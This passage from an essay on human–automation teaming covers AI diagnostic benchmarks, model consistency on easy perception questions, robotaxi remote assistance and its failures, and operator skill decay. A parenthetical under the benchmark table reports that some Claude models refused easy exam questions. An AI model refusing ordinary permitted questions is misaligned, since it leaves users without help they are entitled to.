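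The same work presented Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, and a new version of the study appeared in *Science* in October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of the complex cases. Physicians found it in 36% with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without them. On a second set of more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

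MAI-DxO is one language model playing five doctors, as DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) explains. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases and revises it as evidence arrives. The second chooses up to three tests a round, preferring those whose results would distinguish between these diseases. The third argues against the leading diagnosis and looks for symptoms it doesn't explain. The fourth watches the cost, and the fifth checks the reasoning for inconsistencies.

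In one case in the study, a patient had repeated falls, weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 working alone concentrated on nerve disorders, ordered a series of tests and ended with a vague explanation involving several factors. MAI-DxO connected the gums and teeth with an earlier gastric bypass and a diet with little fruit. It proposed scurvy and ordered a vitamin C test, which confirmed the diagnosis.

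This looks much like top-down reasoning, since the system used a suspected disease to decide which evidence to look for. It is hard to reconcile with Cummings's 2021 claim that no form of AI could reason this way. She could answer, as she did about Watson, that the system was only matching patterns in text, but she would then need to name a test that a doctor's reasoning about scurvy passes and the system's fails.

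A more serious worry is that a model may have been trained on some of the complex cases, since the journal had published them. Memory alone is unlikely to explain the result, because GPT-5 missed the scurvy diagnosis until it worked within the five-role arrangement or a similar one. In the 2025 version of the study, that arrangement raised the accuracy of models from several companies by an average of 11 percentage points.

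The comparison also favors the machine in some ways. The physicians were generalists working alone, whereas a hospital would send such cases to specialists. The Gatekeeper also supplied facts as text. Somebody else had already examined the patient, noticed the bleeding gums and judged them worth recording, so the test left out most of the perception stage of the loop.

An earlier study in *Science* had the same limitation. An OpenAI model, given the profiles and histories of emergency patients, diagnosed 67% of cases correctly or nearly correctly, against 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, pointed out that the model gave second opinions and did not make decisions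 in real time or manage patients. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO directly while physicians assess them independently.

### Easy questions, asked many times

Kelly and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, built *Humanity's First Exam* from questions that people find easy and that at least one leading model had answered wrongly. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 questions in 136 families, each consisting of an original question and three close variants. Eighteen models answered every question six times, without search or other tools.

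The usual score is the share of single answers that are right. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would be right every time. If it gets *c* of its six answers to a question right, the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all correct is

C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(*n*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from *n*. A model with five correct answers out of six has a single-try accuracy of 83%, but its consistency score is 5/15, or 33%. Multiplying the scores of the four questions in a family gives the chance of 16 correct answers out of 16.

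| Model | Single try | All 16 correct | All 16, maths and symbols | All 16, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 75.2% | 51.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 46.5% | 4.1% |

(Some of the shortfall for the two Claude models comes from refusals to answer, which count as failures.)

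Part of the drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors falling at random, would get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time. The top five models, which average about 97% on a single try, reach 85.8% rather than 61% because their errors cluster on particular questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the rest came from questions it sometimes got right.

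Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Models most often misjudged a position, direction or path, or miscounted objects. In 16% of the cases where a model failed a question, the error involved something partly hidden, overlapping or drawn over, such as keys bunched on a ring. The half-covered stop sign poses the same kind of difficulty.

More reasoning barely improved Gemini 4 Carbon's consistency on the visual questions. When Kelly and colleagues reduced its reasoning effort from high to low, its consistency fell by 3 points on vision, compared with 42 points on maths and symbols. This fits the earlier point that planning cannot make up for an inaccurate world model.

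Another type of error fits Cummings's account poorly. In 8% of wrong answers, the model answered the familiar version of a question and missed a changed detail, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose main condition had been altered. These errors came from relying too heavily on expectations, and a system that only assembled the details in front of it should not make them.

### Whether people do better

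The exam is weaker evidence for human superiority than its name suggests. Four people answered each family's original question once, and they were right 90.8% of the time. The best five models scored 96% to 98%, even though the selection of questions favoured people. A question was added only if a model got it wrong, and kept only if at least three of the four people got it right.

Nobody measured how consistent the people were. If a person had a 90.8% chance of answering each question correctly and made errors independently, the chance of getting 16 out of 16 right would be about 21%. Real people would probably do better, because their errors cluster too, but the exam results are no reason to assume that they would beat GPT-6.2 Astra.

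It does show that people and machines find different things hard. Among the 315 candidate questions, people did best on vision, at 84%, and worst on maths and symbols, at 76%. On the final questions, the models did best on maths and symbols, at 98%, and worst on vision, at 83%. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the easiest tasks for people and among the hardest for models.

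Two other tests of perception found larger gaps. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) presents *ActiveVision*, a benchmark whose tasks involve scanning a whole picture or following something through it, for example to count its separate regions. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best of six models, GPT-5.5, solved 9 of 85 problems, or 10.6%, and scored zero on 11 of the 17 types of task. The study dates from July 2026, before the GPT-6 models, so the gap may have narrowed since.

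All eight models first tested on *HumanSightBench* (2026), a larger set of 2,876 perception questions, failed the same 461 questions (16%) in each of three runs. *Humanity's First Exam* reports a similar pattern in one family of spatial questions, where 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant but the other three variants caused few problems. Using a second model to check the first helps little on questions that both get wrong. A person may be a better check on those questions, even if the person makes more mistakes overall.

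These tests show where perception fails, but they use fixed pictures and questions. An unfamiliar situation in Cummings's sense also changes as the person or machine acts in it.

The exam offers one piece of evidence on whether training can close the gaps. Kelly and colleagues wrote new questions and, between May and July 2026, selected ones that the models of the time failed. By November the newest models were answering nearly all of them correctly on a single try, even though most of the questions remained private. Whatever their developers changed, the improvement carried over to pictures the models had not encountered. This suggests that not every gap needs its own fix, though the remaining errors show that some gaps persist.

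### Depth of reasoning and uncertainty

Cummings's diagram assumes that tasks needing deeper reasoning are also more uncertain. Separating the two gives four combinations.

| | Little uncertainty | Much uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| **Shallow reasoning** | Holding an aircraft's altitude with good sensors. Machines do this better than people. | Reading a half-hidden sign or counting overlapping objects. The best models are usually right but still miss some cases that people find easy. |
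| **Deep reasoning** | Proving a theorem from stated axioms. Machines have solved problems that had defeated people. | Diagnosing a new patient, or choosing where to land without engines. Machines beat generalist doctors in simulated diagnosis, but hospital trials are still to come. |

Cummings's diagonal runs from the top left of this table to the bottom right, and her four levels make good sense along it. They fit tasks in the other two corners less well. Proving a theorem takes more reasoning than almost any task in a cockpit, yet it is now reasonable to give that work to a machine. Drivers recognise a stop sign behind leaves without noticeable effort, but Cummings has to class the task as knowledge-based because part of the sign is hidden.

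How hard a task feels to a person is therefore a poor guide to whether a person or a machine should do it. On Flight 1549, working out which runways lay within gliding range was a closed problem once somebody knew that the engines would not restart. Checking the river for boats needed hardly any reasoning, but it depended on seeing whatever happened to be there. A designer who assigned tasks by difficulty would give the runway calculation to the captain and the boat check to the computer, when the reverse would probably be better.

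The bottom right corner should separate uncertainty that a system can remove by asking from uncertainty it has to act under. MAI-DxO could ask another question or order another test, and an unnecessary test in a simulation harms nobody. Sullenberger had three and a half minutes and no way to order tests on his engines. The diagnostic results are better evidence about the first kind of uncertainty than the second.

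### Generative models as a source of uncertainty

Cummings's recent work concerns generative AI, which includes the language models behind most of these results. In an interview, Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), she argues that such models add uncertainty of their own, because a user who types the same question twice may get two different answers. She says this variation makes the models creative but also unpredictable, and that people in medicine, transport and defence underestimate how much it raises the chance of a wrong answer. She says of proposals to let language models control weapons, "There has never been a worse idea," and is equally opposed to putting them inside nuclear reactors.

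Her objection to using generative AI in weapons is conditional. In 2025 she argued for prohibiting it from controlling, directing, guiding or governing any weapon until researchers can model and predict its hallucinations, the false outputs it presents as fact.

Variation between tries is only part of the problem. Engineers can remove most of it by making a model always choose its most probable output, as Kelly and colleagues did with the model that graded their exam. The model should then give the same answer to the same question, but it might still answer wrongly if the picture changes slightly. About half of the exam's shortfall came from questions that a model failed on every try, and removing the randomness would not fix those failures. Repeatable errors would at least be easier to find in testing.

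People are variable too, as Cummings's own account of uncertainty recognises, so her case against generative models in weapons holds only if their errors are more frequent than those of human operators, more serious, or harder to anticipate. The last seems the most plausible, because models fail on things that people find easy, and an operator may not think to check those things.

The most developed reply is *Assured Autonomy* (2026), by Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, who work in operations research, the mathematical study of planning and logistics. They quote Cummings's warning with approval and agree that off-the-shelf models are unfit to run critical operations alone. They propose putting the model inside a structure that limits what it can do, and argue that systems with more freedom to act need more structure.

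An instruction in a prompt does not provide that structure because nothing forces the model to obey it. Dai and colleagues want hard constraints that hold throughout an operation, such as capacity limits that no plan may exceed. They would also test the system under the worst plausible conditions, as if an adversary had chosen them, instead of measuring its average performance. Software would monitor the system as it runs and switch to a fallback when something goes wrong.

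They also propose a different kind of generator. Many image models add randomness at every step, which makes their path hard to certify. A flow-based model draws one random starting point, X₀, and then follows a fixed equation,

dX/dt = v(X, t),

where v gives the direction and speed of change at each point. The same start always leads to the same result, so an engineer can replay a failure exactly. The engineer can also try to design v so that the path never leaves a permitted region. Dai and colleagues present this as a design pattern and do not claim that it performs better in practice.

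This answers Cummings best where someone can write down in advance what must never happen. A constraint can keep a drone inside a set area or stop a reactor controller from exceeding a temperature. It cannot establish that the person in a live image is the intended target, because the software that enforces the constraint relies solely on the model's perception. Constraints address errors in the action stage of the loop more easily than errors in perception, which made up most of the remaining mistakes in the 2026 tests.

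The proposal also depends on people. Dai and colleagues want every warning signal to have a planned response and a person assigned to handle it. That person has to notice the signal, understand it and act in time.

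## How do driverless cars divide the work with people?

Robotaxis already carry passengers on public streets with nobody at the wheel. The software handles perception, cognition and action, but when it cannot interpret a scene confidently, it sends a question to a person in an office, sometimes on another continent. The software thus takes care of practised movement and most traffic rules, while a person supplies judgement in unusual situations, much as Cummings's model recommends.

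Waymo, part of Google's parent company Alphabet, provides most of the evidence. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), its fleet of 3,000 cars gave more than 400,000 rides a week in February 2026.

### One request for help

That month, US Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven driverless-vehicle companies to ask how they used remote staff. Aurora's reply, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), likened the company's assistants to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. Waymo rejects a similar comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight from start to finish. Its agents deal with a car only when the car sends a request.

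Waymo's letter to Markey describes how a request works:

1. The car meets an ambiguous situation and sends a question. It may do this as an extra check even when it could proceed confidently.
2. Waymo's system finds a free agent with the right certification for that type of question.
3. The car stays in control and keeps working on the problem. Waymo says the software resolves the vast majority of requests before anyone answers.
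4. If the question is still open, the agent reviews the scene and sends back a fact or a suggested path.
5. The software checks the advice against its current sensor data, then uses or rejects it.
6. The agent returns to a pool and waits for a request from any car in the fleet.

The average exchange takes "a matter of seconds". Some questions are simple, such as whether a passenger has left the car dirty, while others involve finding a way round an obstacle. In one example Waymo published, the car delayed taking a path its assistant had suggested because a cyclist was about to enter that path.

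Motional's cars send a proposed plan along with the question. The agent can approve it or suggest another, such as changing lanes twice to get round a blocked pickup area. On Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale, a machine that acts once a person approves is at level 5. But the scale has no level for a machine that may not carry out an approved plan if it detects a danger, as is the case with Motional's car.

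The work changes as the software improves. In 2022, about 90% of Motional's remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles, and by 2026 that had fallen to about 6%. (These are shares, so they do not reveal whether the total number of interactions fell.)

People also handle the aftermath of accidents. When a Waymo car hit a pupil in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, a remote agent in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

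### Advice and remote driving

In remote driving, a distant person steers and brakes over a video link. Most of the seven companies say their staff cannot do this, but Tesla allows it as a last resort. Its operators can take over a car moving at 2 miles an hour or less and then drive it at up to 10 miles an hour. Waymo has a tool that lets a specialist prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but the company said in February that nobody had used it outside training.

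Transmission delay matters much more for remote driving than for advice. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 3.5 metres in 250 milliseconds, so a remote driver would see the view from 3.5 metres back. If the steering command took equally long to return, the two delays together would add about 7 metres of travel before the car responded. A quarter of a second adds little for a remote assistant who already needs several seconds to study a scene.

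*Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, collected the companies' figures for one-way delay.

| Company | Typical delay (milliseconds) | Worst case (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 150 to US centres, 250 to centres abroad | – |
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Motional | 300 from car to person, 80 back | – |
| Nuro | 200 | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 |
| Aurora | – | – |
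| Tesla | – | – |

(A dash means that the report gives no figure.)

Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The office found no research or federal standard that sets a limit on delay for remote assistance.

Advice can still arrive too late. Axios' *What self-driving cars can learn from military drones* summarises an article in which Cummings describes a Waymo operator telling a car to turn left because the traffic light looked yellow on the video feed, when it had already turned red.

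Cummings was one of the first researchers to study how people supervise drones remotely, and she sat beside military operators in their trailers. She thinks robotaxi companies are repeating the military's early mistakes with communication delays, control design, workload, training and emergency planning. Confusing controls led some drone operators to shut down an engine when they meant to launch a missile. She says that some companies now operate autonomous shuttle buses with video game controllers, and that confusion over which mode the vehicle was in contributed to a recent crash in Orlando.

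Markey also asked for details of any crash or near miss in which remote assistance had played a part. Motional reported none, Waymo treated the information as confidential, and Tesla did not answer the question. Tesla most needs to answer it, because its remote operators can drive the cars themselves.

### How many people a fleet needs

Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, or one for every 43 cars. About half were in the United States and half in the Philippines. The fleet had grown to 4,488 vehicles by the end of November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). If the number of agents on duty had stayed at 70, there would have been one for every 64 cars, but Waymo had said it would adjust staffing as the rate of requests changed.

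All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often people intervene. Waymo called the number a trade secret. May Mobility argued that companies measure interventions differently, so publishing the figures could mislead people.

Waymo's published totals do limit how much help the agents can give. With 70 agents on duty at all times, they work about 706,000 minutes a week. Spread over 400,000 rides, that is less than two minutes a ride, even if no agent is ever idle. The agents therefore cannot be secretly driving the cars, but a few seconds of advice could still decide whether a ride goes well.

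The number of agents busy at any time is, on average,

cars × requests per car per hour × minutes per request ÷ 60.

The real rates are secret, so suppose that each of 3,000 cars sends one request an hour and each request takes one minute. Handling these requests would keep 50 people busy on average. If the cars send their requests independently, the number of busy people varies with a standard deviation of about 7 (the square root of 50), so a staff of 70 would nearly always have someone free.

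If requests triple, the fleet needs 150 agents. Chance would almost never cause such a jump if the cars were independent, but an event that affects many cars at once could. If a third of the fleet were in one city, total requests would triple once each of those cars sent seven an hour. Seventy agents could answer 70 requests a minute while 150 arrived, so the queue would initially grow by 80 a minute. Harder questions would make the shortage worse because they would take longer to answer.

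### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo had a surge of this kind on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the company had about 1,000 cars there.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. A car may also ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go, a precaution dating from Waymo's early days. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars added to the congestion while they waited for answers.

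Waymo's Chinmay Jain told a city hearing in March 2026 that the cars had handled the early part of the blackout well, The Voice of San Francisco reported. The system became overloaded in the evening, as more cars reached dark junctions and sent requests for checks.

The San Francisco County Transportation Authority counted more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, at least 63 of which someone had to retrieve by hand. According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), the count covered cars stuck for two minutes or more. It may include some cars more than once, since it exceeds Axios's estimate of the local fleet. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. KQED also reported that a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first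 responders. A state law taking effect in July 2026 required companies to connect such callers to a person within 30 seconds.

Cummings largely agrees with Waymo about the cause, telling Physics Today that the cars had stopped because they were waiting to hear from their remote operators. But in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), she said the purpose of remote operations was "for humans to be there when the system is not responsive". She wants the federal government to regulate remote operations and require backup capacity for catastrophic failures. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the stalls looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault.

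Waymo's main remedy was to reduce requests for remote assistance. Jain said the company could now tell the whole fleet about a regional power cut, so that cars at dark traffic lights "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. Waymo also said it had improved staffing for major incidents, but would not say by how much.

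The broadcast is a sensible change. The cars already had a rule for dark junctions, so handling them was rule-based behaviour in Cummings's terms, and people were confirming a procedure the software could follow. People were most needed to judge whether the whole district had lost power, and one person could do that for every car.

But a fleet-wide message would not have cleared all the traffic. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to move particular cars first. An assistant who handles one car at a time may not see which car is blocking the rest.

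The remedy also works only for emergencies that someone has foreseen. Koopman worries about an earthquake, which might produce thousands of different questions about rubble, damaged roads and improvised diversions. Waymo would then need the spare staff that Cummings recommends. But her drone research suggests that supervisors with little to do get bored and become less alert. Extra agents could stay in practice by handling other work until a surge came.

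Spare staff also need a working connection to the cars. The blackout disrupted mobile phone networks as well as traffic lights. Waymo says a car that loses contact can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over, much as some military drones fly to a safe area or land by themselves.

### The school bus

A person's prompt answer can still be wrong. On 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. State law requires drivers to stop for such a bus. According to the preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the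 car drove past the bus.

Nobody was hurt. Markey's office asked whether the agent had lacked an American driving licence or had seen old images because of a slow connection. The agent's location rules out the overseas centres as the cause. A delay of a fraction of a second also seems unlikely to explain why the agent missed the signals on a bus that had already stopped.

The case casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their cars ignore dangerous advice. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there. But it has much less basis for rejecting a person's interpretation of its sensor data, because it requests one only when its own is uncertain.

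Better software would not have needed human help, though cars had also made this mistake before. Waymo recalled its cars in December after Texas officials reported at least 19 illegal passes of school buses, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). A recall of this kind is a software update. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reported a further case on 25 March.

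Five human drivers also passed the bus that morning, four of them before the Waymo car moved. The Waymo car had correctly stopped, and it broke the law only after a person advised it.

Rare human errors add up across a large fleet. If cars made a hypothetical 3,000 requests an hour and assistants answered one in 1,000 wrongly, they would make 72 mistakes a day. Most might be harmless, and the software would catch some of the others. To estimate the danger, regulators would need to know how often assistants intervene, how often they answer wrongly, and what the cars do next.

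### Closed freeways

Remote assistance helps little if the car does not detect that it needs help. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator, describes six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which Waymo cars failed to recognise freeway ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. The company stopped its freeway service and recalled about 4,000 cars after 13 incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*.

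The problem came back after freeway service resumed. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reported that three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101, south of San Francisco, on 5 November. In another incident, a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic on Interstate 280.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It then paused freeway rides in all its markets, the second halt of the year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The restriction will last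 until the company corrects the problems, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*.

On 30 November, Waymo issued two recalls of its entire fleet. One was because its cars drove into closed freeway lanes, and the other was because they failed to stay stopped when police gave hand signals. In 2014, Cummings had named police gestures as a difficulty for automated cars, so at least one of her early examples still applies.

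Waymo could raise the confidence level below which its cars request help. That would catch some doubtful cases but increase the staff's workload, and excessive caution caused the backlog during the power cut. It would not help when the software missed a sign entirely, because the missed sign would not lower the car's confidence. A person watching continuously might notice the sign, but Waymo's assistants do not watch cars between requests. Monitoring every car would need far more people, and their attention would lapse.

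A road authority could prevent some of these errors by sending its planned closures directly to the cars, without relying on the cameras or an assistant. It would have to keep the information current, and the information would seldom include a police officer's decision to stop traffic.

### What the crash figures compare

Despite these failures, Waymo's cars appear to be in far fewer serious crashes than human drivers. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, over their first 127 million driverless miles the cars were in 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same areas.

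Crash rates vary between city streets, country roads and freeways, and comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same areas removes some of that variation. For San Francisco alone, Waymo gives a reduction of 88%, KQED reported. Like the earlier percentage, this figure is for crashes causing serious injury or worse.

Waymo produced both figures and has a commercial interest in them. It also reports its crashes to the federal regulator without asking to keep the descriptions confidential, so outsiders can check much of the Waymo data in the comparison. Crash rates for human drivers are harder to establish, because drivers don't report every minor crash. The German certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance programme in 2025, but it examined training and working practices and did not test the crash comparison.

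The mileage supports much firmer conclusions about injuries than about deaths. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, in roughly 3.3 trillion miles of driving. At that average rate, 127 million miles would involve one or two deaths, so one more or fewer would change the comparison considerably.

The crash figures also omit most of the harm described above. A stalled car can delay an ambulance without hitting another vehicle. The Austin bus case and the Route 101 closure caused no collisions, so neither would have changed the injury rate. Even an excellent crash record doesn't show that a company is prepared for an earthquake.

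The figures also do not separate the car's contribution from the assistants'. Waymo's cars drove those miles with assistants available to answer questions, and the analysis has no matching group of cars without assistants. The result supports using the whole system in place of an ordinary driver, but it does not show whether the assistants make the system safer or mainly keep the cars moving.

### Who is driving?

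The companies say the vehicle always does the driving. Aurora says in its letter that its trucks operate safely without assistants and will pull off the freeway if nobody answers. Zoox says its robotaxis would not act on outdated guidance that conflicted with reality. Both positions fit a 2023 industry guideline that treats assistance as information or advice, separate from driving.

Cummings told Physics Today that no car is truly self-driving, because all of today's cars have remote operators "babysitting them". In *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?*, Koopman accepts that nobody overseas is steering robotaxis through American cities, but argues that remote assistants perform parts of the driving task, such as deciding whether a light is red. He objects to an industry guideline because it implies that the assistants have no role in safety.

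The disagreement is partly about what counts as driving. If driving means steering, braking and avoiding collisions from moment to moment, the companies are right, and the limit of two minutes of help per ride supports them. But a human driver also has to judge whether a bus has its signals on. In Austin, a remote assistant made that judgement and the car acted on it, so Koopman's description fits that case better than the companies' does.

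Waymo's assistants watch the cars less closely than "babysitting" suggests, but Cummings is right that the service depends on them. The companies respond that a car without help can always stop safely. Stopping protects passengers in most situations, but in San Francisco the stopped cars were the problem.

Markey had asked for the share of requests in which a person's answer changes the car's plan, the measurement that would do most to settle the matter. A low share would support Waymo's claim that its software usually resolves these situations without human help. Regulators would still want to know whether the few cases in which the plan changed were trivial or serious, such as those involving school buses.

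The assistants do have more time to respond than many human backups. Motional says its cars are usually stationary or moving very slowly when an assistant becomes involved, so the assistant has a few seconds to study the scene. A person behind the wheel of a partly automated car may have to take over at full speed.

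## Can people take over when automation fails?

A driver who has to take over at speed must be watching the road, know what the car is doing and still be able to drive well. Even an expert may fail when bored, confused or out of practice, and automation can make all three more likely.

### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), argued that automating a process can make its operator's job harder. She was writing mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from cockpits. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

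1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, which is mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails.
2. To take over, the operator needs manual skill, a working knowledge of the process and an up-to-date picture of its state.
3. People gain and keep these abilities by controlling the process themselves.
4. Automation removes most of that practice.
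5. A failure usually calls for unusual actions, so the operator needs more skill than normal at that moment.

Automation leaves operators to take over when it fails, which only someone already in control could do well. The problem grows as the machine improves, because operators get less practice when failures are rarer. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

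Bainbridge cited studies in which experienced operators moved a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while beginners overshot and had to correct themselves. An expert who has spent years only monitoring may perform like a beginner. Operators of manual plants used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone responding to a sudden alarm has no time for this. Bainbridge suspected that the problem went unnoticed in the first automated plants because former manual operators monitored them, and that their successors would never have learned the same skills.

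Monitoring is itself difficult. Engineers often install a computer because it can weigh more information than a person can, and faster. The person monitoring it therefore cannot check each decision as the computer makes it, and can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

The argument is best read as a prediction about systems that fail rarely and quickly, such as airliners and partly automated cars. It doesn't prove that people can't take over, since an operator who deals with alarms all day gets plenty of practice, and a slow failure leaves time to think.

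### Attention fades

Bainbridge concluded from Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments, published in 1950, that even a highly motivated person cannot stay attentive to a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Warm, Matthews and Parasuraman's *Cerebral Hemodynamics and Vigilance Performance* describes five studies that measured blood flow in the brain during vigilance tasks. As people's performance fell, their blood flow slowed too.

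Cummings measured people's brain activity during four hours in a driving simulator. She told Physics Today that it dropped, on average, after about 20 minutes, even though the participants were doing the driving. *Mind the road* (2025), a study of brain activity in simulated driving, attributes falling vigilance in partly automated cars to drivers having less to do, but Cummings's result makes it hard to blame automation alone. Lower brain activity might also mean only that a monotonous road had become easy, not that the drivers were performing worse. In simulators, people supervising an automated car do detect fewer hazards as the drive goes on.

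Psychologists disagree about why people become less attentive when they monitor automation. Some think that people disengage because they have too little to do. Others think that continuous watching is demanding and wears people out. The answer affects design, since extra tasks might help a bored driver but would make things worse for an exhausted one.

### People lose track of what the machine is doing

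An attentive pilot can still misunderstand the automation. An autopilot has many modes, and the same setting can produce different behaviour in each. In January 1992, an Airbus A320 descended into high ground near Strasbourg, probably because its crew had selected the wrong descent mode. A setting that produced a 3.3-degree descent in one mode produced a descent of 3,300 feet a minute in the other, and the crew had about 47 seconds to notice the mistake.

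Cummings's slides from August 2017 report a survey that asked 20 Boeing 737 pilots to name the three ways approach mode, which guides the aircraft towards the runway, can disengage.

| Correct ways named | Pilots |
|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| One | 7 |
| Two | 3 |
| All three | 3 |

Fourteen of the 20 also named a way that does not exist.

On average, the pilots named 1.1 of the three ways to turn the mode off. A quiz may understate what they can do, because practised people often cannot describe their own skills, as Rasmussen observed. The 14 false answers are more worrying than the omissions. A pilot who has forgotten one method can try another, but a pilot who relies on one that doesn't work may believe the mode is off when it is still controlling the aircraft.

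### Alarms overload them

In 2010, an engine failed on a Qantas Airbus A380 flying from Singapore to Sydney. According to Cummings, the cockpit "sounded like a Las Vegas showroom" because nobody had coordinated the alarms. Each alarm may have been useful by itself, but together they took up attention the pilots needed to decide which fault mattered most.

Five pilots happened to be in the cockpit, and they spent about 50 minutes working through the computer's messages before landing safely in Singapore. The flight shows how severe alarm overload can be, but also that a crew can manage it with enough people and time. But a normal crew has two pilots, and many emergencies leave them only a minute or two.

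### Skills decay

Airline pilots fly by hand for only a few minutes of an average flight, so their manual skills are likely to fade. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) tested for skill loss more directly, at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during bowel examinations. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

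Before they began using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. After they began using it, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it. The difference was 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.6 to 10.5 points. All 19 doctors were experienced and had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

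The study did not assign patients or doctors at random, so something other than lost skill may explain the fall. The total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, and busier doctors may have been less thorough. Even with AI, doctors in the later period found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, fewer than they had found without it in the earlier period. Since AI usually raises detection, the patients or the working conditions had probably changed as well.

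Three months is also a short time for experts to lose a skill they had practised thousands of times. They may instead have come to expect a prompt and searched less actively when none appeared. Either way, they would be worse backups if the AI failed. Doctors who have lost the skill need retraining, but those whose habits have changed may need only a reminder to search as if they had never had the AI.

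### Air France 447

Several of these problems occurred together on 1 June 2009, when Air France Flight 447 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigation agency BEA, reconstructs the flight.

The Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet on autopilot. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. The one at the controls had 2,936 flying hours, and his colleague had 6,547. Ice crystals then blocked the probes that measure airspeed.

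| Time after the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The flying pilot takes the controls and pulls the nose up |
| 11 seconds | His colleague says, "we've lost the speeds" |
| 31 seconds | The left-hand speed display is correct again, with the aircraft near 37,000 feet and climbing |
| 46 seconds | A stall warning starts and sounds continuously for 54 seconds |
| About 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
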